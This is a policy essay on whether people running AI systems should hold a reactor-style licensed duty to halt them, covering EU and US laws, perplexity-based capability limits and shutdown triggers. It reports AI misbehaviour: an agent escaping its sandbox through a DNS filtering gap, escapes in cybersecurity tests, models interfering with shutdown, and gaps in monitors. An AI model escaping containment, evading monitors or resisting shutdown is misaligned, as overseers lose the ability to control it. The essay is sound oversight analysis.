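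Waiting often doesn't avoid the risk of a scram either. If the fault will force a shutdown within a few hours anyway, waiting only postpones *r*, and the plant may be in a worse state by then. The argument for waiting is stronger when someone can settle the doubt within a minute or two, or when a repair would make the shutdown safer, as at McGuire.

Working out *p* is more useful to the people who write the scram conditions than to a crew in the control room. An operator has no reliable way to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance while alarms are sounding.

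### When a fixed limit beats judgement

A fixed limit will sometimes make a crew scram unnecessarily, and a skilled crew using its own judgement could avoid some of those scrams. Whether judgement is better overall depends on how often the crew mistakes a real problem for a harmless one.

Suppose 1,000 events reach a scram limit. Keeping the reactor running would be harmless in 990 of them, but in each of the other ten it would carry a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion accident. Scramming all 1,000 times would cost about $2 billion in total, including the risk from the scrams themselves. If the crew decides when to scram instead, each real problem it wrongly dismisses costs $1 billion on average. The crew therefore does better than scramming every time if it dismisses one of the ten, about breaks even if it dismisses two, and does worse if it dismisses three. This comparison favours the crew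 because it assumes the crew recognises all 990 harmless events.

People get shutdown decisions wrong even when they have much more time. *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes how owners decide whether a reactor can keep running after a test or inspection finds a problem. The technical specifications set a time limit when equipment is clearly broken, but the owner has to judge less clear cases.

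In one of his examples, the cooling system for an emergency diesel generator's room is damaged. Staff test it when it is 18°F outside and the generator is off, and the room stays just below its temperature limit. That is little evidence of how hot the room would get on a hot day with the generator running, so it does not justify keeping the reactor on.

NRC inspectors found that the owners of Oconee and Browns Ferry had reached wrong conclusions. Oconee's owner had also missed that the problem affected the plant's other two reactors. These cases don't show how often owners are wrong, but the owners had engineers and no alarms sounding. A shift crew deciding within minutes has neither advantage and may also have a schedule to keep.

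A fixed limit still needs an exception for cases like McGuire or the Thresher. American power plants have one in the emergency rule, and the navy had a similar one. After the Thresher sank, Rear Admiral John Maurer told Congress that rigid reactor procedures might have doomed the crew. Rickover replied that operators were not robots, and that his procedures expressly left captains free to act in an emergency.

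Rickover was right about the text, but Maurer was worried about what a crew would do with only a few minutes to act. The Thresher's most experienced reactor officer had stayed ashore to look after his wife. His assistant had just finished retraining, which Yurso says emphasised the rules for protecting the reactor. To use the exception, the assistant or the captain would have had to think of drawing steam from a scrammed reactor, which their procedures told them not to do, and then send someone to open the valves by hand.

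## Does anyone running an AI system have such a duty today?

As of December 2026, the main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York give no AI operator a personal duty to halt a system. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it will require companies to give some staff the means and authority to stop certain AI systems, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. California and New York mostly leave the matter to each developer's written rules.

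### Three kinds of AI operator

The first group is the engineers who watch a training run. During training, which can last weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers follow the run on charts and get an alert if hardware fails or a measurement jumps. Anyone with the right account permissions can cancel the job with a command. The software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so engineers can resume from the latest copy and lose only the work done since.

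Some training, such as reinforcement learning, is harder to stop cleanly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment to the model. During an attempt, the model may be running programs on other machines, which the engineers also have to shut down.

Staff who run a public AI service manage many identical copies of a finished model. They can block an account, switch off a feature such as web browsing, limit the number of requests, or go back to an earlier version. They can also take the model offline, which cuts off every customer, including businesses that have built it into their own products. They cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded. A business customer, such as a hospital, can stop using a supplier's model but can't shut it down for other customers.

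The third group oversees a company's own AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. AI developers use agents for much of their internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. Separate AI models called monitors read records of what the agents did and flag anything suspicious. Human reviewers then decide whether it is a real problem and how to respond. The company's staff can end an agent's process, cancel its passwords and cut its network connection.

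A monitor often reads the record after the event, so the agent may have finished before a person looks at it. Stopping one agent also may not stop others it has started.

In each setting, somebody can usually halt the system. The law and their employer determine whether they may do so without asking permission and whether they are ever required to.

### The EU's stop button

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The company that develops such a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. The Act's term "operator" covers both, so an operator under the Act is usually a company.

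Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people whom a deployer assigns to this job must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine's output too much;
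- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item is close to a scram switch. Requiring a safe state is sensible, because a machine that stops halfway through a movement could be more dangerous than one that finishes it.

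But Article 14 is a design rule. It gives overseers the ability to stop a system without specifying when they must. It also applies only while the system is in use, so it doesn't cover an engineer watching a training run. Public chatbots and companies' internal agents are covered only if they count as high-risk systems, and many will not.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. That authority probably includes pressing the stop button, since an overseer must be able to stop the system.

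An overseer who always needed a manager's approval before acting would arguably lack the necessary authority. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff and resources, so a company could argue that a quick phone call to a manager is part of how it organises oversight, and neither article settles the question.

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

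Suppose a recruiter oversees software that ranks job applicants and notices that it puts nearly everyone over 50 at the bottom. The recruiter may ignore the ranking or stop the software. Once the company has reason to think the software is discriminating, the company must suspend it. A recruiter who does nothing has not broken a duty of their own under Article 26, but the company may have, depending on whether a court treats the recruiter's knowledge as the company's.

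For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer relies on it. Police and border work may be exempt. Rejecting a match does not require a second person, so the Act makes it easier to reject a match than to act on one. Reactor owners similarly let one operator scram a reactor but required a manager's permission to restart it.

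### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

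Some systems may remain exempt even after that. The rules generally cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to add a stop button. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

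The amendments also treat machinery separately. The European Commission must write safety rules for AI in machinery that reflect the relevant requirements of Article 14, including the means of stopping the AI. The list of requirements to carry over omits Article 26, so factory workers might get a stop button without the rule that their employer must give someone the authority to use it. Other workplace safety law could fill that gap.

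The Act's general rule on staff training became weaker too. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it. The EU said it made the change partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies. Neither version required an examination.

### California's indirect route

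California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. The law covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

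These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, reviews safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and responds to serious incidents. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

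If a developer wrote that any engineer may halt a training run, or must halt it in certain conditions, SB 53 would make that promise enforceable. Reactor owners' procedures became binding in a similar way, but the regulator's list of those procedures specifically included authority over shutdown, which California's list of ten subjects omits.

A developer can also weaken a commitment more easily than a reactor owner can. It has to publish the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval.

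SB 53 does protect some employees from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

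This protection covers telling someone about a danger. If an engineer cancelled a training run and then reported the reason, SB 53 would protect the engineer for making the report, but it does not require the company to tolerate the cancellation.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not expressly require the developer to stop the model in the meantime.

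### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

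The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped earlier provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection.

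New York has one requirement that looks a little like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement identifies the company and its main owners and gives three contacts. Failing to file one can cost $1,000 a day.

The resemblance is slight. The developer files information and pays its share of the regulator's costs, but nobody examines its staff. The contacts receive questions from government, and the act gives them no power over the model.

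### The shutdown rule California rejected

California came closer to a shutdown duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which passed both houses before Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they trained a model large enough to be covered. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself, and every version of it under the developer's control, so a developer would not have had to be able to stop copies that other people controlled. When shutting a model down, the developer would also have had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

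The developer would have had to write a document detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, follow that document as written, and make senior staff responsible for compliance. These rules could have created something like the scram conditions in a reactor procedure, with limits agreed in advance.

The bill would have let each developer choose its own conditions, which could have been so extreme that they would almost never be met. It made senior staff responsible for making sure others followed the rules, but it did not give an engineer on the night shift permission to act alone.

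Newsom wrote that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. He was objecting to the bill's whole approach, so his veto is not good evidence that he opposed the shutdown requirement in particular. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, omitted that requirement.

### Shutdown bills in Congress

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, revived the idea in Congress on July 23, 2026, when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* that they introduced it days after OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing.

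The bill has two main parts, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

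This is much more like the NRC's power to order a reactor to shut down than an operator's authority to scram. It would be useful if a developer refused to act, or if the danger lasted for days. It would help less with an agent that could do its damage in an hour, because three senior officials would first have to hear about the problem and discuss it. During that hour, stopping the agent would still depend on the developer's staff and on what their employer allowed them to do.

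Congress has not passed the bill. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed in the "lame duck" session, before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going further by banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development.

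Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The reactor rules answer all three questions, at least for the clearest cases. The AI laws and bills answer them only in part:

| Law or bill | Status | Who has the duty | What it provides on halting |
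|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | An obligation to build in a means of stopping |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer | An obligation to give overseers authority, and to suspend use in some cases |
| SB 53 | In force | Developer | Nothing specific, but the developer must follow its own framework |
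| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developer | Nothing specific, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer | An obligation to be able to shut down, and to write down when it would |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before Congress | Developer | An obligation to be able to shut down, and authority for the government to order it |

Article 26 is the only one of these that requires a company to give authority to particular people. It also requires those people to have training, but lets the deployer decide what the training covers. Neither the AI Act's oversight articles nor the three state measures would have a regulator examine or license the staff who run AI systems.

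### What developers have published

A developer could create such a duty without a law requiring it. To match the procedure at Nine Mile Point, it would have to list the jobs that carry authority to halt a system without asking permission, and the conditions in which the people in those jobs must halt it.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's release until the company dealt with the committee's concerns. But such a committee is too far from the daily work to stop a training run at short notice.

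OpenAI has also halted a model that was already running inside the company, according to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong post about an inquiry at OpenAI by the evaluation group METR. The commenter writes that OpenAI announced on July 28, 2026 that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and describes the model as largely responsible for the behaviour METR investigated.

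Encrypting a model goes further than switching it off, because nobody can restart it without the key. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can halt a model and control its restart, but it doesn't show that one engineer could have halted it without approval.

Staff who oversee agents also can't use any authority they have unless they know something is wrong. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to watch its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

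## Could AI operators hold a licensed duty to halt?

A narrow duty to halt could work now. An AI developer could require the people who watch its training runs and internal agents to stop them when one of a few written triggers occurs, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment. A duty triggered by a model's level of capability would be much harder to write, because developers disagree about how to measure capability. A personal licence would probably add less than it does at a reactor, at least until someone outside the companies knows what to examine operators on.

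A reactor operator's duty to scram depends on seven conditions: a limit written in advance, instruments that show when it is reached, a working way to stop, a known safe state, enough time for a person to act, an outside examiner, and a separate decision on restart. No AI operator has an outside examiner today, and AI companies decide for themselves when to restart. Whether the other five conditions are met depends on the AI operator's job.

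| Condition | Training run | Public service | Company's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit | Feasible for behaviour, disputed for capability | Feasible for faults and misuse | Feasible for behaviour |
| Instruments | Good for hardware, weaker for behaviour | Partial | Partial and often late |
| Working stop | Usually | Yes, except for copies held elsewhere | Usually, unless an agent has got out |
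| Safe state | A saved checkpoint | An earlier version | Depends on the task |
| Time to act | Days for capability, minutes for behaviour | Minutes to days | Often too little |

### The dispute over perplexity

A reactor's setpoints are based on well-understood physics. Engineers can calculate how far the water level can fall before the fuel overheats, and they set the reactor to trip safely above that point. AI developers cannot make a similar calculation of how capable a model can become before people lose control of it.

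On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains the proposal's two principles, that the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before it passes one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier.

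Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token the model gives a probability to everything that might come next. If the *n* tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, the model's loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

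and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If it gave them 1/2, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2. Lower is better on both measures.

OpenAI published a score of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, while its latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. (These must be on the scale of the loss, because perplexity itself cannot go below 1.)

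A concrete number has the advantage that an engineer can read it off a chart. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that such a number is also harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered on December 4 through its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) gives the figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an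 index of test results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had set the limit at 0.89, an engineer who followed it exactly would have halted GPT-4.5 and let o3 proceed, although o3 was more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar scores.

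Developers could also game a loss limit. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a developer trains a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite and the model appear very weak. An auditor would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

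For an operator's duty, the gap between loss and capability is a worse problem than gaming. Auditors can look for gaming in the design of the training data or the test, but the engineer on shift can do nothing about a limit that stops the wrong model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a loss limit could also encourage more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but would still like developers to adopt the limit, with a third party judging compliance, because they think a flawed standard can be improved later.

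Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on their post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since in 1972 the AEC told reactor owners to address authority over shutdown in writing without specifying what to say, and an industry standard supplied the content. Still, nobody can give an engineer a duty to obey a limit that has no number.

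Even a good capability limit would hardly need an operator with emergency powers. Training loss usually falls smoothly, so staff should be able to tell well in advance when a run will reach the limit, and software can stop it there. A capability limit is more like a reactor's maximum licensed power than a scram setpoint.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would rather combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests are the most useful for operators. If a model can evade its monitors, the people watching it are in much the same position as the crew at Chernobyl, who had to respect a limit that no gauge showed.

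### Triggers that depend on behaviour

A limit on what a system does is easier to write. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent was searching for information inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. When it failed to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

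A developer could turn that episode into a one-line rule requiring the operator to halt the run if an agent in a sandbox reaches an outside machine that is not on the approved list. Another rule could require a halt when the monitoring stops working. The operator could apply either rule without assessing how capable the model is, and an investigator could establish from the logs whether the operator obeyed.

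Such rules depend on the monitors, and METR's findings at OpenAI show that those can have gaps. Monitors can also raise false alarms. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be 100 false alarms a day, and a company that halted everything for each one would get little done. Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce this to an average of one false halt every 100 days, if their mistakes were independent. But two monitors built from the same AI model will share many blind spots, so they could both miss a real escape, just as one bad calibration can disable four reactor sensors.

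It may also be unclear whose operator should have been watching. 北京商报 reports that in July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests of its models and disclosed three escapes. The escapes happened during tests by outside partners, after someone misconfigured the network isolation. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. A duty that covered only the developer's own staff would not have applied to the people running those tests.

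### Stopping, and what is left afterwards

A training run is the easiest of the three to stop. Its weights sit on a disk until someone loads them, so nothing like decay heat remains, although the company must still guard them against theft. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the second such halt in three months. The pause also covered testing and any internal use in which the models operated tools. ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running as usual.

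That was sensible, because stopping a public service can also do harm. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions would lose those checks without warning. A duty for these operators should therefore specify a response for each trigger, such as switching off one faulty feature, and reserve a full shutdown for the worst cases. The reactor rules similarly distinguish a scram from a controlled shutdown.

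If someone has already copied the weights to another company's machines, the developer can only warn people and ask whoever hosts the copy to remove it. OpenAI's Dean Ball also imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). To be useful in cases like these, a duty to halt would have to apply at the first sign that a model or its weights are getting out.

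A shutdown may also fail. A kill switch at OpenAI failed when a model escaped containment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Critics reply that the instructions were ambiguous and that the behaviour mostly disappears when experimenters clarify them.

Agents that stop halfway through a job can leave the work in a broken state. For example, an agent moving a customer database may have deleted the old copy before finishing the new one. The company can reduce this risk by making agents work on copies and save their progress, so that an operator can stop them at any moment. It has to arrange this in advance, as reactor designers do when they make control rods fall without power.

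### Is there time for a person?

American reactor designers may normally rely on an operator only if the operator has at least 30 minutes to act. In OpenAI's September incident, a person learned of the escape up to 18 minutes after it happened. An agent that takes one action every two seconds could take 540 actions in that time. The agent in this incident did nothing worse than chat with another chatbot, but a person who arrives that late would mostly be investigating what had already gone wrong.

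The first safeguard for agents, and for training runs in which the model uses tools, therefore has to be an automatic halt. People have more time to act when a hazard builds slowly, as when dangerous requests to a public service rise over several days. But they may then also have time to consult colleagues, which weakens the argument for letting one person act alone.

### Examiners and restarts

A licensing exam needs stable subject matter. A reactor control room usually changes slowly, but an AI developer may replace its models and monitoring tools within months. An examiner could use a drill to test skills that would remain useful, such as cancelling a run cleanly, noticing that a monitor has stopped reporting, and finding the processes that an agent started elsewhere. It would be much harder to write a fair question about whether an unusual new model is dangerous, since researchers themselves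 disagree about that.

The outside checks now under discussion concern measurements more than staff. Kaplan wants independent auditors to work inside the companies and verify figures for models the public cannot use. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data. Either arrangement could later supply people who know enough to examine operators.

Restarting a training run raises a problem that an ordinary reactor restart does not. If the model has learned to get around its restrictions, that habit is in the weights, and resuming from the latest checkpoint restores it. OpenAI said it would not restart the run behind the September escape but would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. The old run had already penalised this sort of escape, so fixing the filter alone would have left part of the cause in place.

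OpenAI also said it would resume training its latest models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon. This makes the restart a separate decision from the halt, but the same company makes both, and it loses money while it waits. Licensing the engineer on shift would not change that. Someone else with less to gain from the training run would have to share the restart decision.

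### A night shift

Suppose an engineer is alone at 3:07 am, watching a reinforcement learning run on 50,000 chips, when a monitor reports that an agent has reached an address that is not on the list. The company's procedure includes the rule about outside machines.

Software should already have cut the sandbox's outside connection, frozen the agents and saved their records, and the engineer has to check that it has. If any part of the run is still going, the licence requires the engineer to cancel it at once, without phoning anyone first, using a command that does not pass through the system the agents were working on. The engineer then revokes the agents' passwords, looks for anything they started on other machines, and calls the manager on duty.

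The engineer may suspect a false alarm, since a colleague could have added a test server and forgotten to list it. Under a rule like Niagara Mohawk's, the alarm counts as true until someone proves it wrong, so the engineer halts the run first and asks about the server afterwards. Watching for another ten minutes would breach the licence even if the server turned out to be harmless.

The engineer would not be allowed to restart the run. A version of Vogtle's procedure would suit this case. If staff know the cause and have fixed it, and every safeguard worked, the project head and a safety reviewer from outside the project could jointly approve a restart. If the cause is unknown or a safeguard failed, the decision would go to a senior safety officer and, if the law provided for one, an outside auditor. They would also have to choose a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared.

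Suppose it was only the forgotten server. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, the run costs $150,000 an hour. The last checkpoint was 30 minutes old, so halting wastes $75,000 of work. The chips then stand idle for eight hours until the reviewers are satisfied, which wastes another $1.2 million. The total is about $1.3 million, somewhat less than the value of the electricity a reactor fails to sell after a scram. The company could reduce this loss by giving the chips other work.

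By the same reasoning as for a scram, the halt would be worthwhile if continuing had more than about a 1 in 800 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. One needless halt a month would cost around $15 million a year, which a large developer could afford. One every night would cost about $465 million a year, and managers would soon find a way around the rule.

A halt for a real escape could cost far more. If the company had to abandon a two-week-old run, it would lose about $50 million of computing. The person who approves the restart would feel most of the pressure to avoid that loss, because the engineer's part, halting the run, costs little by comparison.

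### The case for the duty

The duty makes one named engineer on shift responsible for halting the system. Without it, an alarm at a large company may reach dozens of people at once, and each can assume that someone else is dealing with it. The reactor rules give several people the duty to scram, but each of them holds it individually.

A fixed trigger also saves that engineer from having to win an argument. At Grand Gulf in 2016, an operator apparently recommended a scram but lost the argument to a confident supervisor. An AI engineer would face similar pressure from a research lead who understands the model better and has a deadline. Saying that the licence requires a halt is a stronger answer than citing a bad feeling, and a junior engineer can give it without claiming to know more than the research lead.

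Part of the argument for such a duty comes from the companies' own leaders. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reports. OpenAI has also said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that developers need shared rules so cautious ones do not fall behind. If every developer's engineers had the same duty, a company would lose less ground to rivals by obeying it.

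OpenAI halted its training twice without any licensed operators. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that after the first incident the company was also moving resources towards safety. So a developer will sometimes accept the losses from halting. But a duty to halt would matter most in the first hour, and OpenAI announced the wider September pause five days after the escape. A decision at that level is closer to the NRC ordering a plant to shut down than to an operator pressing a scram button.

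### The case against it

The lack of agreed triggers is a serious objection to a broad duty. Kaplan's and Lorica's criticisms concern limits on companies, but they apply even more strongly to a licence, because it would be unfair to punish an engineer for crossing a threshold that experts cannot define. Rules about behaviour avoid much of this problem, but they cover less because they apply only after an agent has engaged in a listed behaviour.

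Many of the most worrying hazards would not appear on a shift engineer's screen. A model might have learned to behave well only when it detects a test, and researchers could need weeks of experiments to find that out. As at Davis-Besse, someone with access to evidence that emerges slowly, and the authority to act on it, has to make the decision to halt. Licensing shift staff could make things worse if managers took an uneventful shift as proof that the model was safe.

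Human operators could still be a useful backup even though they are too slow to catch a fast AI agent. Reactor operators are also slower than the automatic trips, yet they scrammed Salem by hand when those trips failed. But a manual halt is useful only if something remains to stop. A reactor stays in place while operators respond, but an agent can copy itself or finish its work in minutes.

A licence might also show little about the holder's competence. The NRC can examine people on reactors because it has decades of experience with machines that behave in known ways. An AI regulator would start with few examiners and no agreed syllabus, and might end up testing only whether applicants knew the company's manual. Lorica plans to watch how much of the work of developing new models AI does in 2027. AI's share of the work also matters for licensing, because if AI agents do most of the monitoring,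 the licensed person could end up approving summaries of events that nobody has independently checked.

Licensing could also let companies shift blame onto operators. Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl's staff for a disaster caused in large part by the design of the control rods. An AI developer whose monitoring failed could similarly blame the engineer for not acting. To prevent this, the law would have to keep the company responsible for the monitoring instruments and the stop mechanism, and excuse an operator who had no way of seeing the condition that required a halt.

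These objections are mainly reasons not to copy the reactor licence in full. The comparison is weakest for public services and copied weights, where the operator has no single machine in front of them. It is stronger for a training run inside one company's data centres, where the system's location is known and a paused run is much safer than a scrammed reactor.

### Weaker versions

With an automatic halt and a human backup, software would stop a run or an agent when a trigger occurred, and a person would make sure that it had stopped. This option suits fast agents best and needs no licensing system. The automatic and manual halts should share as little as possible, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. The NRC wants manual scram controls to connect after the computers' outputs for the same reason. The manual command should use separate accounts that agents cannot change, and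 staff should test it on real runs. People who only confirm what software has done may lose the habit of acting first, so some drills should simulate a failure of the automatic halt.

An AI company could limit the duty to set triggers. It would list perhaps five or ten events and require whoever is on shift to halt when one occurs. Operators would be allowed, but not required, to halt for any other reason. This drops the reactor rules' vague condition about "jeopardy", which would be very hard to enforce against someone watching a system that nobody fully understands. A single company can also adopt this duty before any law exists. A regulator could later add triggers based on other companies' incidents, much as the NRC sent the lessons of Salem to every reactor owner.

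The list would go out of date quickly, and a company could fill it with events so extreme that they never happen. Publishing it would help, because outsiders could ask why it left out an escape like the one in September.

Under **company certification**, the developer would train and examine its own operators, and a regulator would approve the programme without testing each person. Part 53 allows this for reactors, but only at plants that would stay safe whatever their operators did. AI developers cannot show this about their systems, so operators would get a lighter check where their actions matter more. However, the scheme would be cheap and quick to set up, and a regulator could use drill records from several companies to work out what a proper examination should contain.

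A certificate would do little by itself to protect an engineer from retaliation by a manager, since the company that issued it could withdraw it. Any of these versions would work better with a legal ban on punishing someone for a halt made in good faith. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, and a legislature could extend that protection to people who stop a run because of a danger.
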